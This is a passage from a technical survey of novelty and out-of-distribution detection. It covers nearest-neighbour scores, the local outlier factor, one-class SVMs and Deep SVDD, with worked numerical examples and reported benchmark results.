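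The random error of f̂ is then at most of order 1/√(nh^(2d−v)), apart from a logarithmic factor. This is larger than the usual 1/√(nh^d) because f̂ itself becomes very large when the data lie on a thin surface. Dividing by h^d₀ instead of h^d corrects the scale and gives an error of order 1/√(nh^d₀). The correction multiplies f̂ by the same number everywhere, so a detector that uses only the ranking needs neither the correction nor the value of d₀.

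This result compares f̂ with its own average, the blurred density, so it leaves out bias. Kim and colleagues argue that the blurred density is often a good enough target, but for novelty detection that depends on what the blurring hides.

The second limit is that a mixture's volume dimension is the lowest among its parts. If copies of one placeholder image make up 1% of a dataset, the volume dimension is zero, however complicated the other images are. A low value for the whole dataset therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates for every class. Differences in intrinsic dimension between classes also distort the ranking, because as h shrinks, f̂ grows in proportion to h^(−(d−d₀)), which is faster on surfaces of lower dimension. With h = 0.1, ten extra intrinsic dimensions can reduce f̂ by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so a single threshold would put nearly all the false alarms in the higher-dimensional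 class.

*Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (Kendrick, 2025) accounts for the bias. If the data lie on a set that is a smooth surface almost everywhere, and the density is also smooth, the typical error is of order n^(−2/(4+d₀)). This is the rate for β = 2 with d₀ in place of d. The result also covers sets with corners and crossings, such as the set of vectors with only a few non-zero entries.

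Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, obtains a similar result for level sets estimated with DBSCAN, a widely used clustering method. DBSCAN finds inputs with enough neighbours within a fixed radius and links those that are close together. If the density falls at a steady rate outside the level set, the Hausdorff error is of order n^(−1/(2+d₀)), apart from logarithms. With 50,000 inputs, n^(−1/(2+d₀)) is 0.46 for d₀ = 12, compared with 0.99 if the data fill all 768 dimensions. Jiang also shows how to estimate d₀ from the same sample.

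### What the surface and the noise must be like

Jiang assumes a smooth surface of finite size with no edges. The surface must not bend too sharply or come too close to itself, because otherwise a ball around one point could contain data from an unrelated part of the surface. Jiang and Kendrick both assume that every normal input lies exactly on the surface.

Real features are unlikely to meet the last assumption. Even slight independent noise in all 768 coordinates gives P an ordinary density in the whole space, so the volume dimension of P is 768. The low-dimensional rates can then apply to the estimate only while the window is much wider than the noise.

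Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over a flat 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, inside a 768-dimensional space. Ignoring the edges of the cube, a new normal input is typically 0.38 away from the closest of 50,000 training inputs. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate puts two noisy copies of the same input about 0.39 apart.

The noise can leave the ranking intact because it affects all pairs almost equally. It adds an average of 0.154 to each squared distance, with a standard deviation of only about 0.013 for two inputs that were 0.38 apart. But an anomaly without such noise would have only about half as much added to its squared distances, so it could appear closer to the training data than a normal input does.

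### When the minimum volume is zero

If P lies exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, it has no ordinary density, and a set of zero volume can hold 95% of the data or all of it. Excess mass has the same problem, because the whole surface has an excess mass of 1 at every level.

Kendrick fixes this by defining density with respect to a different reference measure, Hausdorff measure, which is length on a curve, area on a surface, and the corresponding quantity in higher dimensions. The minimum-volume set then consists of the parts of the surface where the data are densest. Rigollet and Vert's general bound also allows reference measures of this kind, provided the density estimate is accurate enough with respect to them.

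If size is measured by surface area alone, a minimum-volume set can include any amount of the surrounding space without getting larger, because everything off the surface has zero area. Adding ordinary volume to surface area prevents this. The density of P is then unchanged on the surface and zero elsewhere, so every level set with a positive λ lies entirely on the surface.

If the distribution of OOD inputs has an ordinary density, they land on the surface with probability zero. In principle, a detector that knows the surface can then catch all of them with no false alarms by flagging everything off the surface.

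A blurred density leads to the same conclusion without changing μ. Kim and colleagues point out that the blurred density is an ordinary density even when P has none. With a normal kernel, moving five bandwidths away from a flat surface with evenly spread data reduces the blurred density by a factor of about 270,000.

With a finite sample, however, we do not know where the surface is between the training inputs. In the noiseless 12-dimensional cube example, Devroye and Wise's method flags 5% of normal inputs when the balls have a radius of 0.43. The table gives its detection rate for OOD inputs at various perpendicular distances from the cube's surface.

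| Distance from the surface | Share flagged with 50,000 training inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 94% |

A detector given the surface would flag every input at distance 0.1 from it. With 256 times as much data and smaller balls, the method would still catch only 28% of them.

Fitting a plane to nearby training inputs would work much better here, because the distance to the plane does not depend on gaps between inputs along the surface. A 12-dimensional plane needs at least 13 points, which in this example lie within about 0.49 of the new input's position on the surface. Over that distance, a surface that curves like a sphere of radius 1 moves about 0.12 away from its tangent plane. On such a surface, the plane could not reliably separate OOD inputs at distance 0.1 from normal ones.

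## Nearest-neighbour distance as a novelty score

Devroye and Wise's method accepts a new input if at least one training input lies within a fixed distance of it. A common extension requires at least k training inputs within that distance. The novelty score is then r, the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training input.

### From distance to density

If r is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training input, the ball of radius r around x has volume c r^d, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

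1. If the density f changes little inside the ball, the ball's probability is about f(x) times its volume.
2. The ball holds k of the n training inputs, so its probability is also about k/n.
3. Setting the two equal gives the estimate f̂(x) = k/(n c r^d).

Only r differs between inputs, so ranking them from largest r to smallest is the same as ranking them from lowest estimated density to highest. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) uses k−1 in place of k, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The density values themselves are almost meaningless in high dimensions, because at d = 768 a 1% error in r changes f̂ by a factor of about 2,000.

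Suppose the ten training readings are 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.9 and 6.0. On a line, the ball is an interval of length 2r, so with k = 2 the density estimate is 2/(10 × 2r), or 0.1/r.

| New reading | Distance to nearest | Distance to second nearest | Estimated density (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 6.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.05 |

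With k = 1, the reading at 6.1 looks as normal as the one at 2.7 because it is next to the stray training reading at 6.0. With k = 2, it is the most novel of the four. Like a larger bandwidth, a larger k makes the estimate less noisy but blurs the density more.

### Local outlier factor

A single distance threshold works badly when some normal data are tightly packed and others are spread out. Suppose five training readings are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and five more are at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. A new reading of 1.0 is well outside the dense group, while a reading of 13 is in the middle of the sparse one. With k = 2, their distances to the second-nearest training reading are 0.7 and 1.0, so any threshold that flags the reading of 1.0 also flags the reading of 13.

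Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed the local outlier factor for such cases in 2000. It compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours:

1. For each training input o, find its k-distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest fellow training input.
2. Define the reachability distance from x to o as their actual distance or o's k-distance, whichever is larger. This prevents very small distances from dominating the result.
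3. Average the reachability distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. The local density at x is one divided by this average.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density at x.

A factor near 1 means that x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger factor means that x lies in a much sparser region than they do. The reading of 1.0 has reachability distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so its local density is 1.54. Its two neighbours both have a local density of 6.67, which gives a factor of 4.3. For the reading of 13, the local density is 0.5 and its neighbours average 0.42, which gives a factor of 0.8. The factor therefore ranks the reading of 1.0 as more novel than the reading of 13, as we wanted.

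The accepted region no longer estimates a minimum-volume set in ordinary volume. The k-nearest-neighbour density estimate is 0.14 at 1.0 and 0.10 at 13, so a minimum-volume set would include the reading of 1.0 before the reading of 13. The local outlier factor in effect measures distance in units of the local spacing, which is again a different assumption about where anomalies occur.

That guess was wrong in one test on deep features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) compared the two scores on the same CIFAR-10 network in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. The local outlier factor had an average FPR@95 of 40.1%, against 11.1% for plain k-th-neighbour distance. Training had pulled the images of each class close together, so there may have been few differences in density left for the local outlier factor to correct.

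### Ranks as p-values

A distance of 0.7 means little by itself. In 2009 Zhao and Saligrama proposed replacing it with a rank, and Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, developed the theory further. Their score is

p̂(x) = the share of training inputs whose own k-th-neighbour distance is at least r(x).

The detector flags x if p̂(x) is at most α. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 training inputs are at least as far from their k-th neighbour as x is from its own. Then p̂(x) is 3%, and the detector flags x at α = 5%.

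Root and colleagues prove that, at any fixed x, p̂(x) converges with probability one to p(x) as the training set grows. Here p(x) is the probability that a random normal input has a density no higher than f(x). The points where p(x) ≥ α form the density level set with mass 1−α, which is the minimum-volume set. The proof assumes that the density is smooth, has no flat parts and is supported on a unit cube, and that k grows in proportion to n^(2/5). It relies on counting training inputs in shrinking balls. With enough data, these counts reflect the density, so comparing two neighbour distances gives the same answer as comparing two densities.

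Root and colleagues also define a p-value for anomalies whose density q is known but not uniform. It uses the ratio q/f instead of f, and q cannot be estimated from neighbour distances in the normal sample.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Their bound on the random error of p̂ depends on how many cones of a fixed width are needed to cover all directions, because one training input can be a close neighbour of only a limited number of others. Six cones cover the plane, and the number grows exponentially with d. Even in the plane, with k = n^(2/5), the bound guarantees a random error below 0.01 with 95% probability only with about 10²⁹ inputs.

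Actual performance in two dimensions is far better than that. In a simulation with 600 training inputs drawn from two normal distributions, and anomalies drawn uniformly, averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours gave an AUROC between 0.919 and 0.925 for k from 5 to 40, compared with 0.929 for the best possible detector.

Searching the training sample for every new input takes time, so Root and colleagues also train a faster function to reproduce the ranking. They state an error bound of e^(−2nε²) for its p-values, which does not depend on dimension. However, the proof assumes that the fitted function ranks inputs by their true density, which they show only for the function that minimises the expected loss. The bound therefore does not remove the slow convergence rates of density estimation.

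### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues applied the distance to the features of a trained classifier:

1. Compute the feature φ(xᵢ) of every training image from the layer before the class scores.
2. Divide each feature by its length, so that every feature has length 1, and store the results.
3. Do the same for the new image.
4. Find the distance from its scaled feature to the k-th nearest stored one. This is the novelty score.
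5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, usually chosen to accept 95% of normal images.

The scaling in step 2 proved essential. On ImageNet, with a network trained to place images of the same class together, it reduced FPR@95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without scaling, the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. Sun and colleagues attribute this to normal images having longer feature vectors than OOD images. Longer vectors are further apart at the same angle, so normal images could be further from their neighbours than OOD images.

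A similar failure occurs with the standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions. With 50,000 training inputs, a new input from the same distribution is about 35.6 from its nearest neighbour. An OOD input from the narrower distribution with standard deviation 0.8 is only about 32.0 away, so it gets a lower novelty score. Scaling to unit length makes the two distributions identical and raises the AUROC from nearly zero to 0.5. Scaling can do better on real images because their features also differ in direction, but it removes any novelty that shows only in the length.

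In the original experiments, nearest neighbours did much better than Mahalanobis distance, the distance to a class mean after rescaling by the covariance matrix. The table gives the average FPR@95. Contrastive training here means training that places images of the same class together.

| Normal data and network | Training | k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | standard | 29.2% | 37.9% |
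| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | contrastive | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | standard | 54.7% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | contrastive | 38.5% | 63.2% |

The error rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. With standard training on ImageNet, the neighbour score wrongly accepted 10.9% of Textures images but 78.2% of images from Places, a collection of scenes.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000, which is close to the number of training images in a class. The score is therefore closer to a distance from most of a class than to a measure of local density, which may explain why it needs so few stored images. When they kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced k to 10, the FPR@95 was 54.3%, practically the same as with all of them. The ball that reaches from a test point to its kth neighbour still holds the same share of the stored images, so its expected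 radius hardly changes.

### Later comparisons

Mahalanobis distance does better than the nearest-neighbour score in more recent results. Janiak and colleagues tested both on twelve ImageNet networks. The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 40.1%, much better than the 52.7% for the classifier's highest class probability, a common baseline. But plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 37.2% and beat the nearest-neighbour score on nine of the twelve networks. A Mahalanobis variant proposed by Janiak and colleagues had the best average, 35.3%. All these networks are transformers, whereas the ImageNet results in the table come from a ResNet-50, so the choice of network may account for much of the reversal.

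Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, include the score among their baselines for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. The score can be computed only for objects that the detector has boxed. On the benchmark they set out to improve, one standard detector drew no box in up to 59% of the images in an OOD set. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflected the unknown objects it missed.

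A large neighbour distance does not always mean that the classifier is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of fresh images of the same kind. The networks also classified simulated images without added noise well, but the detector flagged between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the network and on k. It flagged at most 33% of real radar images taken from similar angles, although the networks classified these less accurately, and between 65% and 96% of real images taken from a much higher angle. By the strict definition, the noise-free images are OOD and the detector was right to flag them, but it would have misled a user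 who wanted to predict classification errors.

### The theoretical guarantee

Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that connects their detector to the Bayes rule, which accepts an input if its probability of being normal is at least some value β. They assume that a share ε of test inputs is OOD and that these are uniformly distributed over the region where the normal density is low. Let q₀ be the OOD density in that region. The argument has three steps:

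1. By Bayes' rule, an input in this region has a probability of at least β of being normal if f(x) ≥ βεq₀/((1−β)(1−ε)).
2. Replace f(x) with the nearest-neighbour estimate, which is proportional to 1/r^(d−1). The exponent is d−1 because features of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.
3. The condition then becomes an upper limit on r, which is exactly the detector's rule.

The theorem therefore shows that thresholding r gives the same decisions as a Bayes rule with estimated densities. It does not show that these estimates are accurate or give an error rate for any sample size. Like the argument for minimum-volume sets, it assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed. A user also does not know ε or q₀.

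### Distance concentration

In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether nearest neighbours mean anything in high dimensions. Under broad conditions, as Ghosal and colleagues restate the result, the expected value of

(D_max − D_min)/D_min

goes to zero as the dimension grows, where D_min and D_max are the distances from a point to its nearest and furthest neighbours. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube needs sides of 0.9958 to hold ten of the points on average, so it covers almost the full range of every coordinate.

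Concentration does limited harm to novelty detection because it also makes nearest-neighbour distances, which the detector compares across inputs, less variable. In the 768-dimensional normal example with 50,000 training inputs, the furthest training input is only about 20% further away than the nearest one. If OOD inputs come from the same distribution shifted by 10 units, the typical nearest-neighbour distance rises from 35.6 to 36.8, about 3%. But this distance has a standard deviation of only about 1.5% among in-distribution inputs, so the AUROC is still about 0.94.

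Irrelevant dimensions are a more serious problem. If we keep the shift at 10 units and increase the number of dimensions to 7,680, the AUROC falls to about 0.70. The new dimensions add random variation to every distance without helping to separate the two groups.

The usual reply to the concentration result is that real data form clusters, an exception Beyer and colleagues recognised. Suppose the normal data consist of two such 768-dimensional distributions with centres 40 units apart. Two inputs from the same class are typically 39 apart, and two from different classes 56 apart. An OOD input halfway between the centres is about 40 from its nearest neighbour, which is easy to distinguish from the usual 35.6. Clustering does not help with OOD inputs that land inside a class, as near-OOD images are most likely to do, because all distances there are again about equal.

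### Hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović described a related problem in *Hubs in Space* (2010). In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point.

The squared distance between x and a training input y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. If the data are centred at zero, training inputs near the centre have a small |y|², which tends to bring them closer to every other input. In the 768-dimensional example, |y|² averages 768. A training input two standard deviations below this average has a squared length of 690, which reduces its squared distance to every other input by 78. For a typical x, squared distances to the training inputs have a standard deviation of only 68.

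A small part of the training sample can therefore determine most of the scores. If an unwanted image is a hub, it may make many OOD inputs look normal. A larger k reduces the influence of any one hub. Scaling features to unit length makes |y|² the same for all of them. However, features that point in the average direction can still become hubs.

### Training on a subset of features

Ghosal and colleagues address concentration by changing how the network learns. For each image and class, the network multiplies every feature entry by its weight for that class and sums only the s largest products to get the class score. Training otherwise proceeds as usual, and the detector applies the k-th-neighbour score to the resulting features.

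On CIFAR-100, with a quarter of the 342 entries selected, this reduced average FPR@95 from 47.2% to 31.3% without reducing classification accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, FPR@95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. The method requires training a new network, so it cannot improve a detector for a network that is already trained.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than these results. They prove that the gap in estimated density between normal and OOD regions is at least the true gap minus an error of order

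(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k.

With k = 20 and n = 50,000, the first term is 0.98 for 342 dimensions and 0.91 for a quarter as many, so using fewer dimensions hardly improves the bound. The selection also applies only when the network computes class scores, and the detector still measures distance with all 342 entries.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the benefit came from which entries the network learned to use, and only part from the number of dimensions. Choosing the same number of entries at random during training gave an FPR@95 of 42.2%, and choosing the least relevant ones gave 64.0%.

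### Industrial inspection with few images

Nearest-neighbour methods have been especially successful in factory inspection, where a detector may have only a few photographs of defect-free parts. PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022), compares small patches instead of whole images. It uses a network trained on ImageNet to compute a feature for each patch of the defect-free photographs, and stores a representative selection of these features. For a new photograph, it measures the distance from each patch's feature to the nearest stored feature, and bases the image's novelty score on the largest of these distances. PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of industrial objects and materials.

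AnomalyDINO, by Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), uses patch features from DINOv2, a network trained on many unlabelled images. With one defect-free photograph per product, it reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD, compared with 93.1% for the best earlier method.

One photograph can be enough because it supplies many patch features: 1,024 for a 448 by 448 pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide. Parts of the same type look much alike, so these patches already show most of what a good part should look like. A scratch also changes a few patch features considerably, whereas it might barely affect an average over the whole image. The network has already learned from many other images which visual differences matter, so the detector does not have to learn this from the factory's photographs.

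The 1,024 patches all come from one part under one set of lighting conditions, so they are not equivalent to 1,024 independent training inputs and contain no information about how much acceptable parts differ from each other. If acceptable parts vary in colour, a detector fitted to one photograph may flag every colour except the one in that photograph.

The threshold must also apply to whole images. If each patch of a good part had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, at least one of the 1,024 patches would exceed it in practically every image. To flag only 5% of good parts, the chance per patch would have to be about 0.005%. Setting the threshold from the highest patch score in each image avoids the independence assumption, but each calibration photograph then provides only one score. So although a factory can fit the detector with one photograph, it needs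 many more to set the false-alarm rate reliably.

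## One-class support vector machines and their deep versions

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary that depends on only some of the training inputs, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector compares every new input with stored training features. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) gave the full account of the method in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Deep SVDD later applied a similar idea to training neural networks.

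### Separating the data from the origin

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Each kernel corresponds to a map Φ into another space, usually with far more dimensions, where k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The user fixes Φ by choosing the kernel, whereas a network learns its feature map φ. Here x can be a raw input or a feature from a network.

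With a Gaussian kernel, every Φ(x) has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1. Any two mapped inputs are less than 90 degrees apart because k is always positive. The mapped data therefore occupy one part of a sphere around the origin, and a plane can separate them from the origin. The further the plane is from the origin, the smaller the cap it cuts off the sphere. The one-class SVM looks for a distant plane that leaves most of the training inputs in the cap:

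minimise ½|w|² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training input.

- w is a vector perpendicular to the plane.
- ρ is the offset, which puts the plane at distance ρ/|w| from the origin.
- ξᵢ is the slack, the amount by which training input i falls short of the plane.
- ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A small ν makes slack expensive.

We can solve this without ever computing Φ, by attaching a weight γᵢ ≥ 0 to each training input's constraint:

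1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σ γᵢΦ(xᵢ).
2. Doing the same for ρ gives Σ γᵢ = 1.
3. Doing the same for ξᵢ shows that γᵢ is at most 1/(νn).
4. Substituting these results leaves the dual problem, which is to minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢγⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to the limits on the weights in steps 2 and 3.

The detector then computes g(x) = Σ γᵢk(xᵢ, x) and accepts x if g(x) ≥ ρ, so −g(x) is a novelty score.

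For example, take three training readings at −1, 0 and 1 volts, with σ = 1 and ν = 0.5. Solving the dual problem gives the outer readings a weight of 0.5 each and the middle one a weight of zero. The function g is 0.568 at the outer readings and 0.607 at the middle one. The offset is 0.568, so the detector accepts everything from −1 to 1 volts. The middle reading can be discarded after training because its weight is zero.

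### What ν controls

The training inputs with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training inputs outside the accepted region and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the limits on the weights.

With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02. The weights sum to one, so a single stray input can contribute at most 2% of the total. Every input strictly outside the region has the maximum weight, so at most 50 inputs can be outside. At least 50 weights must be non-zero for the sum to reach one.

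The bounds can be loose on a small sample. The conference version, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000), gives a two-dimensional example with ν = 0.1 in which 3% of the training inputs were outside the region and 24% were support vectors. As the sample grows, both shares converge to ν, provided P puts no probability on individual points and the kernel is smooth enough, as the Gaussian is.

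At ν = 1, no weight can exceed 1/n. The weights must still sum to one, so they all equal 1/n and

g(x) = (1/n) Σ k(xᵢ, x).

This is the kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ, up to a constant factor, so thresholding g gives a plug-in level set. The user has to choose the threshold because any ρ at or above the highest training value of g solves the optimisation problem. With a smaller ν, some inputs in crowded areas can have little or no weight, so g no longer follows the density there.

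### The smallest ball in kernel space

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin set out in full in 2004, encloses the mapped data in a ball instead of cutting them off with a plane. It chooses a centre a and radius R to

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to |Φ(xᵢ) − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

SVDD penalizes how far points fall outside the ball rather than how many do, which avoids the NP-hard problem of choosing which points to leave out. The problem is then convex and can be solved with standard methods, but the solution may not be the smallest ball that contains the same fraction of points.

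The dual of SVDD maximises Σ γᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢγⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) under the same constraints on the weights as the one-class SVM. If k(x, x) is the same for every x, the first sum is constant, so the two methods have the same weights. The squared distance from Φ(x) to the centre is then a constant minus 2g(x), so they also accept the same region. This holds for the Gaussian kernel and any other kernel that depends only on x − x′.

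SVDD and the one-class SVM can differ for other kernels. If k(x, x′) is the ordinary inner product, SVDD fits a ball around the data and the SVM fits a flat boundary. But if every feature vector has length 1, as in the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, the ball and the flat boundary enclose the same cap of the sphere.

### What the original theory proves

The original generalisation theorem bounds the probability that a new normal input falls outside a slightly enlarged region, which we get by lowering the threshold from ρ to ρ − ε. For a Gaussian kernel with no training inputs outside the region, the bound is of order

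(|w|²/ε²) × (log² n)/n.

Inputs outside the region add a term to the bound that grows with their total slack. The theorem holds for any distribution P, but it does not apply to the region defined by the original threshold, so Schölkopf and colleagues advise lowering the threshold when the detector will be used on new data.

The bound also depends heavily on the bandwidth. If σ is so small that no two training inputs are similar, every weight is 1/n, |w|² is 1/n, and g is 1/n at each training input. Halving the threshold means ε = 1/(2n), so |w|²/ε² is 4n and the bound is above 1 and so useless. The region is then a collection of tiny balls around the training inputs, and nearly every new input falls outside it and is flagged.

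If σ is very large, |w|² is close to 1 and halving the threshold gives a bound of about 4/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the enlarged region extends about 1.2 bandwidths beyond the data, so it may accept most anomalies too.

The theorem does not establish whether the region has minimum volume. The optimisation favours regions that are small in kernel space, and Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that this notion of size depends on the kernel.

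### Convergence to a truncated density

Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, showed that the method can recover density level sets if the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows. They fix the threshold at 1 and write the problem as

minimise (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − g(xᵢ)) + λ|g|²,

where |g| is the length of g in kernel space and the fixed number λ takes the place of ν. They also scale the Gaussian kernel so that it integrates to one. The limit follows in three steps:

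1. As σ goes to zero, |g|² approaches the ordinary integral of g².
2. As n grows, the average over the sample approaches an integral weighted by the density f.
3. We can then minimise f(x)(1 − g(x)) + λg(x)² separately at each point, for g(x) up to 1. The solution is g = f/(2λ) where f is at most 2λ, and g = 1 where f is higher.

The function g therefore converges to the density f truncated at 2λ. Its level sets estimate those of f at any level below 2λ, and their excess mass converges to the maximum possible value. These results require f to be bounded and have bounded support.

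The bandwidth σ must go to zero slowly enough that nσ^(d+ε) grows without limit for some ε > 0. Vert and Vert print this condition as σ = o(n^(−1/(d+ε))), which is reversed, because their error bound requires σ to decrease more slowly than n^(−1/(d+ε)). Their proof uses σ = n^(−1/(4d)). For 50,000 inputs in 768 dimensions, σ is then 0.996, compared with 1 for a single input, and halving σ would take 2³⁰⁷² times as much data.

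For a reasonably smooth truncated density, the bound on the excess of the one-class SVM's training objective shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4+3d)) for n inputs in d dimensions. With 50,000 inputs, this factor is 0.05 in one dimension, 0.58 in 12 and 0.99 in 768. Like the rates for density estimates, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a typical deep feature space.

### Why ν should not equal the false-alarm rate

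Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, found that setting ν = α can work badly even in two dimensions, although the share of inputs outside the region converges to ν. They drew 1,000 points from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 7.5), and tried to estimate the 95% minimum-volume set. With ν = 0.05, no bandwidth gave a good approximation, even when they used the true set to choose it.

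The truncation may explain this. In Vert and Vert's limit, ν equals the integral of min(f, 2λ), the total mass left after truncation. In this example, ν = 0.05 truncates the density at about 0.0007, but the density at the boundary of the 95% set is about 0.0040. Because g is flat on both sides of that boundary, thresholding g cannot recover it. The region where f is at least 0.0007 holds 99% of P, so to leave out 5%, the SVM must also flag some inputs on the flat part, and which ones it flags depends on small sampling errors.

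Thomas and colleagues recommend a larger ν and a separate threshold:

1. Train the SVM on 80% of the data with ν = 0.4.
2. Choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the remaining data.
3. Repeat with other random splits and average the resulting functions, after subtracting each one's threshold.

In the example, ν = 0.4 truncates the density at about 0.0105, so the boundary at 0.0040 lies where g still follows the density. Any ν above about 0.2 would achieve this. The recommended procedure beat the standard one for a wide range of bandwidths. It also gives nested regions when the user changes α, whereas retraining with a new ν can classify the same input as normal at α = 5% but novel at α = 1%.

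A second experiment compared the procedure with a kernel density estimate on 500 points in two to eight dimensions. The two methods did about equally well in two and three dimensions, but the density estimate deteriorated much faster in higher dimensions. The comparison may exaggerate the SVM's advantage, because Thomas and colleagues set the SVM's threshold on held-out data but set the density estimate's threshold on its own training data, where the estimate is too high.

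One way to choose the bandwidth σ is to minimise the area under the mass-volume curve for masses near 95%. This requires uniform sampling to estimate volumes, so its proponents advise against it above about ten dimensions. Users of deep features therefore often rely on a rule of thumb. By default, scikit-learn sets 2σ² to the number of dimensions times the variance of the feature values. For a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, this gives σ = 19.6, which is so wide that the SVM ranks inputs almost entirely by their distance from a weighted average of the training data. Scikit-learn's default ν is 0.5, so a user who keeps the built-in threshold will flag about half of all normal inputs.

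### Deep SVDD

The one-class SVM learns a boundary but leaves the kernel unchanged. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained the feature map as well. Their method, Deep SVDD, adjusts a network's weights W to bring the features of normal inputs close to a centre c:

minimise (1/n) Σ |φ(xᵢ; W) − c|² + (κ/2) Σ |W_l|².

The second sum runs over the network's layers, and κ controls how strongly training discourages large weights. The novelty score is the squared distance from φ(x; W) to c. Another version includes a radius R and penalises only the features outside it:

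minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, |φ(xᵢ; W) − c|² − R²) + (κ/2) Σ |W_l|².

This resembles SVDD with a learned map in place of Φ, and ν again bounds the share of training inputs outside the ball. But the problem is no longer convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

### How the network can collapse

The first term of the loss is zero if the network gives the output c for every input. Such a network fits the training data perfectly and cannot detect anything, because anomalies also land exactly on c. Ruff and colleagues identify several ways to reach this solution, along with design rules that block them:

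- If all the weights are zero and the network has no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), its output is the same for every input. If c equals this output, the entire loss is zero. The user must therefore choose a different c and keep it fixed, since a trainable centre could move there. Ruff and colleagues use the average output of the network before this training begins.
- If a hidden layer has bias terms, the network can set that layer's weights to zero and pass on only the biases. Later layers can turn this constant into c. Deep SVDD therefore uses no bias terms.
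- If an activation function has an upper limit, as the sigmoid does, a large weight on an input that is always positive can keep a unit close to that limit. The unit then acts as a bias. Deep SVDD therefore uses unbounded activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

These rules prevent one kind of collapse. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the output, so the network cannot give the same non-zero output for all possible inputs. But it can still give the same non-zero output for every image it receives in practice. If every factory photograph has a white pixel in the same corner, for example, the network can use that pixel as a bias and produce that output whatever the manufactured part looks like.

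The rules also restrict the choice of network, which Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* can lead to worse features. They instead add a term to the loss. One version penalises the network when the features in a training batch vary too little. This rules out a constant output but does not specify which differences the features should preserve.

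### Volume in a space the network can reshape

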